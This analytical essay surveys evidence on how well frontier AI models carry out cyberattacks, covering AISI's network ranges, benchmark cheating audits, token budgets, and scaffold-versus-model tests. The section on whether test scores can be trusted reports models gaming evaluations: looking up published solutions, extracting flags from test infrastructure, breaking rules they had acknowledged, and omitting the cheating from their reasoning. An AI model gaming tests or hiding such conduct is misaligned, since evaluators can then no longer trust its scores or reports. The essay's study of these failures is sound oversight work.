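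These ranges are easier than real networks, as AISI pointed out. The Last Ones had a deliberately weak route for the model to find. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. This matters because a model that gets through in three runs out of ten can try again in a test, while on a monitored network the first failure that sets off an alarm might end the attack.

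Outsiders can't run The Last Ones, so *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open set of ranges, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, that scores two parts of an attack separately. In the first part, the model tries to break into 15 real web applications from outside. In the second, it starts with a foothold and tries to spread through eight company-like networks with 156 machines in total. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the spreading tasks. With concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

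Some of these networks are lightly defended with honeypots, which are decoys that no legitimate user would touch, and security software on individual machines. The models got past some of that software, but they also triggered honeypots, left warning signs and often failed to repeat a success on the next run. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems they tested could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

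### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with hardened networks, active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has the hardened network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that carries out sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. AISI planted no route through it, so nobody could know for certain, or tell the models, that a successful attack was possible.

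AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI says more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it. According to Constantin's figures, the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

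The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

Twelve wins in a row is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would manage it only about 7% of the time. AISI also noticed that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

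The test has several limits, and some of them are serious:

- AISI switched the models' cyber safeguards off, and what it tested in GPT-6.2 Astra's case was a version from before the public release. OpenAI then released the model with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra checks on anyone who wants fuller access.
- No security team was watching. The automated controls ran, but nobody investigated an alert or threw the attacker out.
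- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says that they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold would.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the job easier or harder, since a smaller network has fewer ways in but is also easier to find one's way around.

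The setup error is the most frustrating of these because nobody knows how much it helped the models. Liu and colleagues' results suggest it may have helped a lot. GPT-5.5's success rate on their break-in tasks was only half its rate on their spreading tasks, although the two kinds of task are not strictly comparable. The next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold. The models also had no internet access during the test, which if anything made their work harder.

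AISI tested only OpenAI's models but expects to test other developers' models. It regards the results as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

### Which objections survive

The Zero Energy results make it unreasonable to dismiss range results as the product of easy targets. In every attempt, the models found routes that AISI had not planted, through a network that specialists had tried to secure. This answers the best objection to the April results, which was that The Last Ones was designed to be beaten, with a planted route and weak defences, and that even the best model still failed more often than it succeeded.

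However, the result does not show that Anthropic's April claims about Mythos Preview were right. AISI did not run that model on Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released three months after the Mythos announcement, made no progress on it. In the spring, it was correct to say that nobody had shown a model beating a well-defended network, but that is no longer true.

Zero Energy does not answer the objection about detection, because it cannot show whether the models would have gone unnoticed, kept their access or done any damage on a live network. Other evidence suggests they would be caught fairly often, at least where somebody is looking. GPT-6 Astra passed only about half of Irregular's evasion tasks, and the older models in Liu and colleagues' tests fell for decoys. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable,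 and it warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some share of British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. A detectable attack can still succeed if the company takes a day to respond to the alarm, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run finished in less time than that.

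In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, but in AISI's it broke into a hardened network in all eleven attempts. The most likely explanation for the difference is that "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. Irregular's targets are individual products, some of which their makers have spent years defending. AISI's target was a whole network, where the attacker can choose among many machines and needs only one workable path. If so, the models' success is better evidence of how hard it is to secure a network than of how strong the best-defended software is.

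### Trials with people

In every test described so far, the model works alone, so none of them measures uplift. Meta ran an uplift trial in 2024, but that year's models were so much weaker than today's that its results are now mainly of historical interest. This is a standing problem for uplift trials, because they take time to organise and models improve in the meantime.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a more recent comparison from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Security teams with AI solved the company's challenges faster, but the top human team still solved more of them. This suggests that in the summer of 2026, AI saved skilled people time but did not yet beat the best human work. The comparison is weak evidence about uplift, because the best team in any group may rank first because of its members rather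 than its tools.

A contest between security teams is even weaker evidence about beginners. People worry most that models could turn someone with no training into a competent attacker, and such a contest cannot test that. A proper trial would randomly give some novices access to the model and set all of them a task that most would fail without it.

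## Whether test scores can be trusted

A test score can be too high if the model got the answer without solving the problem, or too low if the testers gave the model too little time, poor tools or bad instructions. These errors don't cancel out, because they mostly affect different tests. Cheating inflates scores on public puzzles whose solutions are online, while tight limits lower scores on long, difficult tasks, which matter more for judging how dangerous a model is.

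### Cheating on public puzzles

The highest estimates of cheating come from Dreadnode, an American company that sells a platform for running AI agents on security work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench. The models could search the web, where people have posted solutions to many Cybench puzzles. Each model tried each puzzle under three sets of instructions. One did not mention cheating, one asked the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and one listed forbidden actions, with automatic failure as the penalty.

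Kouremetis and colleagues audited all 1,518 attempts. An AI judge read the full record of each attempt, a program searched the same record for patterns that suggest cheating, and a person settled the cases still in dispute. An attempt counted as cheating if the model searched for the puzzle's published solution or looked for the flag in the test's own files and infrastructure.

When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated in 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1%. Every model cheated at least once except an older DeepSeek model, which didn't pass any puzzles.

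| Instruction | Attempts with cheating | Passed | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Asked not to cheat | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Threatened with failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

(The middle row leaves out one model, whose run under that instruction produced no valid attempts.)

The last column suggests that the 37.1% figure exaggerates how much cheating adds to a score, because a model that looks up an answer may have been able to find it by itself. When asked not to cheat, the models solved 36.0% of the puzzles honestly, so a fairer estimate is that cheating raised the average score from about 36% to 41.5%. Kouremetis and colleagues write that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times, based on GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles but solved only two honestly. When asked not to cheat, GPT-5.4 solved nine honestly, and Claude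 Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest solutions to 20. The audit is therefore better evidence that models take shortcuts than that they lack the skill the puzzles test.

"Cheating" may be an unfair word for the first set of attempts, because nobody had told the models not to search the web, and a person given a puzzle and a search engine without any rules might well look up the answer too. The models' behaviour under the sternest instruction is harder to excuse. Eight models still cheated their way to at least one pass, and in seven attempts a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 attempts to 25, but attempts to get the answer from the test system itself rose from 15 to 20.

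Differences between individual models deserve less weight, because each model tried each puzzle only once per instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four puzzles through chance alone. In a shorter version of the paper for Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the warnings made four models cheat more. The full paper is the better guide, and it attributes such increases to noise.

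### Why an earlier audit found almost none

In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's testing centre CAISI, reported that 0.3% of the centre's Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. Dreadnode's figure of 37.1% is more than a hundred times as high.

The cheating rates from CAISI and Dreadnode differ partly because CAISI divided by all attempts, while Dreadnode divided by successful ones. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes by all 506 attempts gives 15%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

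The rest comes from what the two groups counted and what they gave the models. CAISI counted a case only if a person had confirmed that the cheating produced the answer, and it called the result a lower bound. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model tried to cheat, even if its search found nothing useful. CAISI reviewed old logs of models from 2024 and 2025 and found four confirmed cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's earlier model o3. Those models had to reach the web through general coding tools, while Dreadnode's models were newer and had a search tool. Kouremetis and colleagues add that other testers' standard instructions may already discourage cheating. They also cite a third audit, the Meerkat study, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts, or 3.4%.

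So no single cheating rate can be subtracted from every published score. CAISI itself found a much higher rate, 4.8%, on its private version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which the model must exploit a known vulnerability on a server. The scoring program checked only whether the server ended up in a certain state, such as being unresponsive. Several models achieved this with a generic denial-of-service attack, without exploiting the assigned vulnerability. The benchmark's developers have since closed some of these loopholes.

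Unlike looking up an answer, this kind of shortcut can be useful in a real attack. An attacker who wants a server offline will accept any method that works, but a published solution doesn't help against a target that nobody has broken into before. ExploitGym's rule against using unassigned flaws raises the same difficulty, because a real attacker could use those flaws too.

### Cheating in private tests

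Cheating would matter more if it had inflated the results that governments rely on. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. Its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

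These rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI says its staff read the transcripts of all its published capability tests by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in the results it reports. This is a serious check, but it can only rule out cheating that the staff would recognise. AISI found the easier checks don't work well. When it asked models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. CAISI warns that reading only a sample of transcripts may miss behaviour this rare. AISI expects the problem to get harder as models improve.

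The risk that models looked up the answer seems fairly small for the most important recent result, because the models that beat Zero Energy had no internet access and no planted route to find. They could still have benefited from a fault in the test, such as the setup error that AISI disclosed.

Developers' own scores are harder to judge. Kouremetis and colleagues read the safety documents of seven developers. Four of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) test for cyber abilities, but none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic removed cheated attempts from its software engineering scores for Opus 4.7, but did not report doing the same for cybersecurity. Readers therefore have to take the cyber scores on trust, which the companies could fix with fairly little work. The lack of reported checks doesn't show that the scores are inflated, since a model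 without web access can't search for solutions.

Cheating can make a result close to meaningless when a test has only a few hard tasks. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. Its tasks are in software engineering, not cybersecurity. METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if cheated attempts counted as failures and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It also noted that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had reviewed the post before publication, and it cautioned against mistaking this arrangement for formal oversight.

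### Too few tokens, too few tools

The opposite worry, that tests make models look weaker than they are, goes back at least to 2024. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which the models of the time did badly at exploiting flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, thought this was partly because of how the tests were set up. In a project called Naptime, the team gave models a debugger, a way to browse the code, and the chance to reason and retry, and reported scores up to 20 times higher on Meta's tests. GPT-4 Turbo was in both sets of results, so newer models can't explain the difference.

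Testers now routinely give models tools, and the main dispute is over how many tokens to allow them. Until late 2025 a larger token budget made little difference, because models tended to get stuck early and stay stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

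Long attacks need even more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million. Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's limit of 100 million, so a low score on a range like this may only reflect the token limit.

The token budget has a large effect on headline numbers. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success, is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across several subjects. AISI's cyber trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at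 2.5 million.

AISI nevertheless used the smaller budget for its best-known estimate, that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed budget keeps old and new models comparable, but acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. The estimate is also uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

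At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That would put off very few attackers, even if a petty criminal won't spend as much as a government laboratory. McFadyen and colleagues reasonably want testers to report results at both ends of the budget range, because the low end shows what almost anyone could do and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do.

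A more serious objection is that people can excuse any failure by saying the model would have done better with more effort, which is hard to refute. AISI responds by plotting success against budget and checking whether the curve has gone flat. If it has, more tokens in the same set-up probably won't help, although a better scaffold still might. Every model AISI tested on a set of medical questions levelled off within the usual budget. Lee and Brumley found that most models on ExploitBench stopped short of the top level with turns left, so those failures are more convincing evidence of the models' limits than a failure on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens.

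McFadyen and colleagues' method may also have raised some scores, because the models could submit many answers and, in the cyber tests, learned at once whether they had succeeded. These conditions are realistic for hacking, though, since attackers can usually tell when they have got in.

### Saturation and hidden ceilings

A larger token budget can't raise a model's score once the model has solved every task. Only six of AISI's self-contained cyber tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. AISI therefore can't tell from these tasks how much longer a task either model could handle, or which model is better.

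Other testers have run out of tests that are hard enough. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, had dismissed the public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated". Slater sells AI attack testing, so he has some commercial incentive to say this, but AISI's experience suggests the same.

A benchmark can saturate well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. The research group Epoch AI looked for such limits when it compared models across about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to work from, which puts the highest achievable score near 95%. Epoch AI suspects that the real limit is lower still, because CyberGym's instructions don't make it clear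 that the model must crash the program through the flaw described. A model can therefore crash the program through a different flaw and get no credit.

This bears on Newport's argument that Mythos Preview was only an incremental improvement, since the rise he cited, from 66.6% to 83.1%, was on CyberGym. Against a ceiling of 95%, the older model, Opus 4.6, was about 28 points short and Mythos Preview about 12. Mythos Preview had therefore removed more than half of the avoidable failures, which sounds less incremental. But Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, and by that figure Mythos Preview removed only a little over two-fifths of them. The apparent size of the improvement depends on the ceiling and on which run of Opus 4.6 one uses.

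ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they thought only 60% to 70% of its 898 cases could lead to arbitrary code execution with the standard defences off. Epoch AI used the midpoint, which leaves about 584 achievable cases. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of the whole set but 27% of the achievable cases. If OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the same defences off, its score of 42.4% becomes about 65% on this basis. ExploitGym can still separate future models, but it has less room to do so than the raw scores imply. The highest achievable score would be lower still with the defences on.

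GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on the original ExploitBench, but noze gives it only 39.0% on the version rebuilt with recent flaws. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included public discussion of the old ones, in which case its perfect score partly measured memory. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the lower one is the better guide to how the model would do on a newly discovered flaw.

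Some skills have no good public benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, as opposed to exploiting them. Irregular's FrontierCyber has since filled part of that gap, but it is private.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

One of the year's most repeated comparisons went wrong because people used the same name for two different models. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through the model's development. A few weeks later AISI tested GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reported that it matched Mythos Preview.

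People who concluded that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic had read the published scores correctly, but those scores came from an older version of Anthropic's model. Some also argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's danger, because OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 without any catastrophe. But Epoch AI and The Decoder both point out that the partners in Project Glasswing had a newer and stronger checkpoint. When AISI tested that checkpoint, it did better on The Last Ones and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

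Many benchmarks in the first comparisons added to the confusion because, according to Epoch AI, scores on them were already near the maximum. Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The newer Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits. That is probably right, but the index alone is weaker support than it looks. The 90% intervals overlap, running from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, and many of the scores come from the developers. The best evidence is Mythos Preview's large lead at the top level of ExploitBench, although GPT-5.5 did better on ExploitGym's Linux cases.

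### What ten runs can show

AISI usually runs a model about ten times on a range because each run is long, so luck can greatly affect the measured success rate. A 95% interval contains the true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The exact version excludes any rate that would produce a result at least this extreme in the same direction less than 2.5% of the time. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate *p* at which *p*¹² = 0.025, or about 74%.

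| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (early), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview (newer), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The first two rows don't support any ranking of the models. Together, the models succeeded in five of twenty runs, and three to two is the most even split possible with five successes.

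Even the increase from 3 successes to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The claim that the newer checkpoint is stronger therefore needs other evidence, and Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's index provide some.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result is much firmer. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, and the difference is too large to be luck. Even if Sol made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures in the fifteen combined runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455 if the two models were equally good. But the runs can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the interval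 for its success rate is 72% to 100%.

GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to compare with Mythos Preview, because the two models attacked different networks. If Zero Energy is the harder range, as AISI intended, then GPT-6.2 Astra is very probably ahead of the early Mythos Preview, whose interval on the easier range only goes up to 65%. The newer version's interval goes up to 88%, so we can't conclude the same about it.

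All these intervals account only for random variation between runs. The setup error on Zero Energy was present in every run, and no run had a security team. A hundred more runs would narrow the interval without showing how often the model would succeed from outside the network or against people trying to stop it.

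## Whether the skill lies in the model or in the system around it

Even when nobody disputes a score, it can be unclear how much of it is due to the model and how much to the system around it. Several companies have run tests relevant to the claim by AISLE's Fort that the system matters more than the model. Like AISLE and Anthropic, they all have something to sell, but most published enough detail for outsiders to compare the tests.

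### Small models and isolated code

Fort chose two of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's network file-sharing code, for which Mythos Preview had also built an exploit. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code, which Fort considers the subtlest of Anthropic's examples. He extracted the relevant function (a self-contained block of code) for each flaw and asked eight small or cheap models to look for security problems in it. Each model answered in a single response, without tools.

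All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that by Fort's estimate costs roughly 800 times less to run than Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, explained it in full. It also proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2 explained part of the flaw. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code safe.

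In a third test, Fort showed more than 25 models a harmless piece of code that looks dangerous. Several small models correctly identified it as harmless and most of the large ones didn't, which he took as further evidence that security skill doesn't simply grow with model size. This test deserves less weight than the other two because the code came from a well-known public exercise, Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 now pass it.

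Isolating the code removed most of the search. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and someone looking for an unknown flaw has to decide which parts to read closely. Fort gave the models a single function and told them where its input came from. Some of his prompts also hinted at which behaviour of the code to consider, which can be a large part of the answer when the flaw is subtle.

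Fort said all this himself. He called the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a scan with no help, and replied that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the scaffold has already succeeded in narrowing the search, a step the experiment skipped. Schneier and Lie were less careful with the result. They wrote that AISLE had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes", when in the experiment every model recovered the analysis of one bug and a single model recovered the analysis of a second.

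*Will It Mythos?* (2026), an independent benchmark from the blog I've done some things, separates recognising a flaw from searching for it. It collects nine bugs that Mythos had found, each in the version of the code from just before the repair. Several models could identify all nine when somebody pointed at the bug and said what to look for. The benchmark tests whether models can find them without that help. A bug was included only if Opus could recognise it, so the collection can't show how often models miss a bug that is pointed out to them. The models' success at identifying all nine does suggest that Fort's FreeBSD result was not a fluke.

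### The repaired function

On 9 April, Fort updated his post after Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran both versions of the function through his models. They found the flaw in the unrepaired code every time. Six of the models completed three runs each on the repaired code, and in 12 of those 18 runs they wrongly called it vulnerable. GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong all three times.

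This makes the original score of eight out of eight much less impressive. The models had pointed to the right lines, so they weren't just guessing. But most of them could not tell the flawed function from the repaired one, and several invented reasons why the repair would not work.

False positives matter so much because flawed functions are rare. Suppose a model checks a program with 10,000 functions and catches all 10 that are flawed. The table shows how many false reports it would also make.

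| False alarms on sound functions | False reports | Real reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 6,660 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

The first row uses the rate from Fort's repaired function, which is an unusually hard case because it looks almost the same as the flawed one. The rate on ordinary code should be far lower, but even at 1%, a maintainer would read eleven reports to find one real flaw.

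Suppose a share *p* of functions are flawed, and the model flags a share *s* of the flawed functions and a share *f* of the sound ones. The share of its reports that are real is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in a thousand, *f* has to fall to about one in a thousand before even half the reports are real.

A second check can help a lot. Suppose the false alarm rate is 1%, and the check rejects 95% of the false reports but also two of the ten real ones. That leaves eight real reports and about five false ones, which one person could read in a day or two. Fort also concluded from Brower's challenge that the models need a system around them to catch their errors. But a check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the report. A model asked to review its own finding may well repeat the error.

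### Whole files instead of single functions

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, tried the experiment without isolating the relevant code. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times, then repeated the test with only the relevant function. The table shows how often each model's main finding identified the right flaw, at least in part.

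| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

These three models succeeded in 2 of 48 runs when given the whole file and in 40 of 48 when given the function alone. They were much larger than most of the models Fort had used, but they still depended on someone else to find the right function. The two other models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, had one partial success between them on whole files, when Qwen partly explained the OpenBSD flaw.

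Some of the failures were near misses. Opus 4.6 reached the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but it put a different finding first. A system that followed up every suspicion might have caught the flaw in those runs.

Semgrep's summary, that no model found either bug without "extremely revealing hints", is a little harsher than the results in its tables. In one run, Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD bug when given the function and no further hint. Semgrep also marked strictly, since full marks on the FreeBSD flaw required details that no model supplied in any run.

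Eight runs can also miss a skill that would be useful to someone willing to run many more. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a two-in-three chance of failing all eight, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred. Anthropic ran many attempts in parallel. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, so we don't know how it would have done in eight runs with the same plain request.

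Another security company, Vidoc Security, got much better results from two of the same models by changing the system. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to divide a file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk and could look up other files as needed. In effect, the software isolated the code as Fort had done by hand, but without being given the flaw's location.

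Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, along with a flaw in the cryptography library Botan. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly succeeded on flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's runs. If the two set-ups were equally good, all three successes would fall to Vidoc by chance only once in 165 times. This is probably the clearest evidence in the dispute that a scaffold can determine whether a model succeeds. But GPT-5.4 failed with the same scaffold Vidoc used for Opus, so the model mattered too.

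Vidoc Security had still chosen the files in advance, and it did not count false reports from the other chunks (the FreeBSD file had 42 chunks). Scanning a file cost up to $30. At that price, scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel could cost about $1 million, so somebody would still have to decide which files were worth scanning.

### A cheap scanner for a whole kernel

AISLE's answer was to make checking each file so cheap that nobody has to choose which files to check. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner called nano-analyzer. A cheap model writes a short briefing on a file, searches the file for flaws, and then sceptically reviews its findings over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner treats every file the same way and never runs the program.

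Fort first tried it on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired one. Three of these models had also taken the earlier test, so their results show how the change affected them.

| Model | Found the flaw: function alone | Found the flaw: scanner, whole file | Accepted the repair: function alone | Accepted the repair: scanner, whole file |
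|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The smallest model stopped raising the false alarm but lost one detection. Qwen3 32B lost two of its three detections and gained nothing. Three runs per cell is very few. The file-level test also counted only false alarms about this one flaw, so the scanner may have raised others.

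Fort then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel for ten hours, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. People working with coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found that some were real. The FreeBSD maintainer of the affected code confirmed one bug, and AISLE reported another, in networking code, that appeared to be about 26 years old. AISLE spent less than $100 on model use for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs combined, not counting the reviewers' time.

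This was a much better test of Fort's argument than the isolated snippets, because nobody knew in advance where the new bugs were. But the scanner's instructions were tuned for common memory errors, a category that includes the FreeBSD flaw. When Fort tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE's full product had already found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably detected only a handful. He did not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, the harder part of the original challenge.

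The blogger clearbluejar later repeated part of the work in *System Over Model, Tested*, running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run changed that impression. A single run with models this small doesn't reliably show whether they can find a flaw.

AISLE's stronger evidence comes from its commercial system, which it says has found more than 200 CVEs using widely available models. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes six of these, found in curl just after Mythos had reported nothing more there. But outsiders can't test the system's parts separately to see what each contributes.

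### One system, different models

A tester can find out what a model adds by changing the model and keeping the rest of the system the same. XBOW did this with its penetration-testing software in the spring. It took open-source web applications with known flaws, set them up as live sites and allowed each model 80 actions, such as running a script. A model passed only if it proved it could exploit the flaw.

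Ziegler (2026) reported in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the site's source code. If Opus 4.6 missed 30 flaws in 100, a 42% reduction would leave Mythos Preview missing about 17, and a 55% reduction about 14. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. When XBOW removed access to the live site in a separate test, every model did worse. Mythos Preview's performance fell least, which Ziegler took as further evidence that its greatest strength is reading code.

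The ranking also depended on whether XBOW compared the models by text written or by money spent. Mythos Preview was far more precise than the others for the same amount of text, but it was not the best for the same money. Ziegler expected it to cost about five times as much as an Opus model, so a cheaper model could keep trying for longer. Its judgement was also uneven. When XBOW asked models whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Anthropic model, though XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku 4.5.

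Ziegler called a model "a brain without a body", and XBOW sells the system that serves as the body. Yet XBOW's own results show how much a better model helps. XBOW (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than the older GPT-5 did with it, so the newer model more than made up for the missing code.

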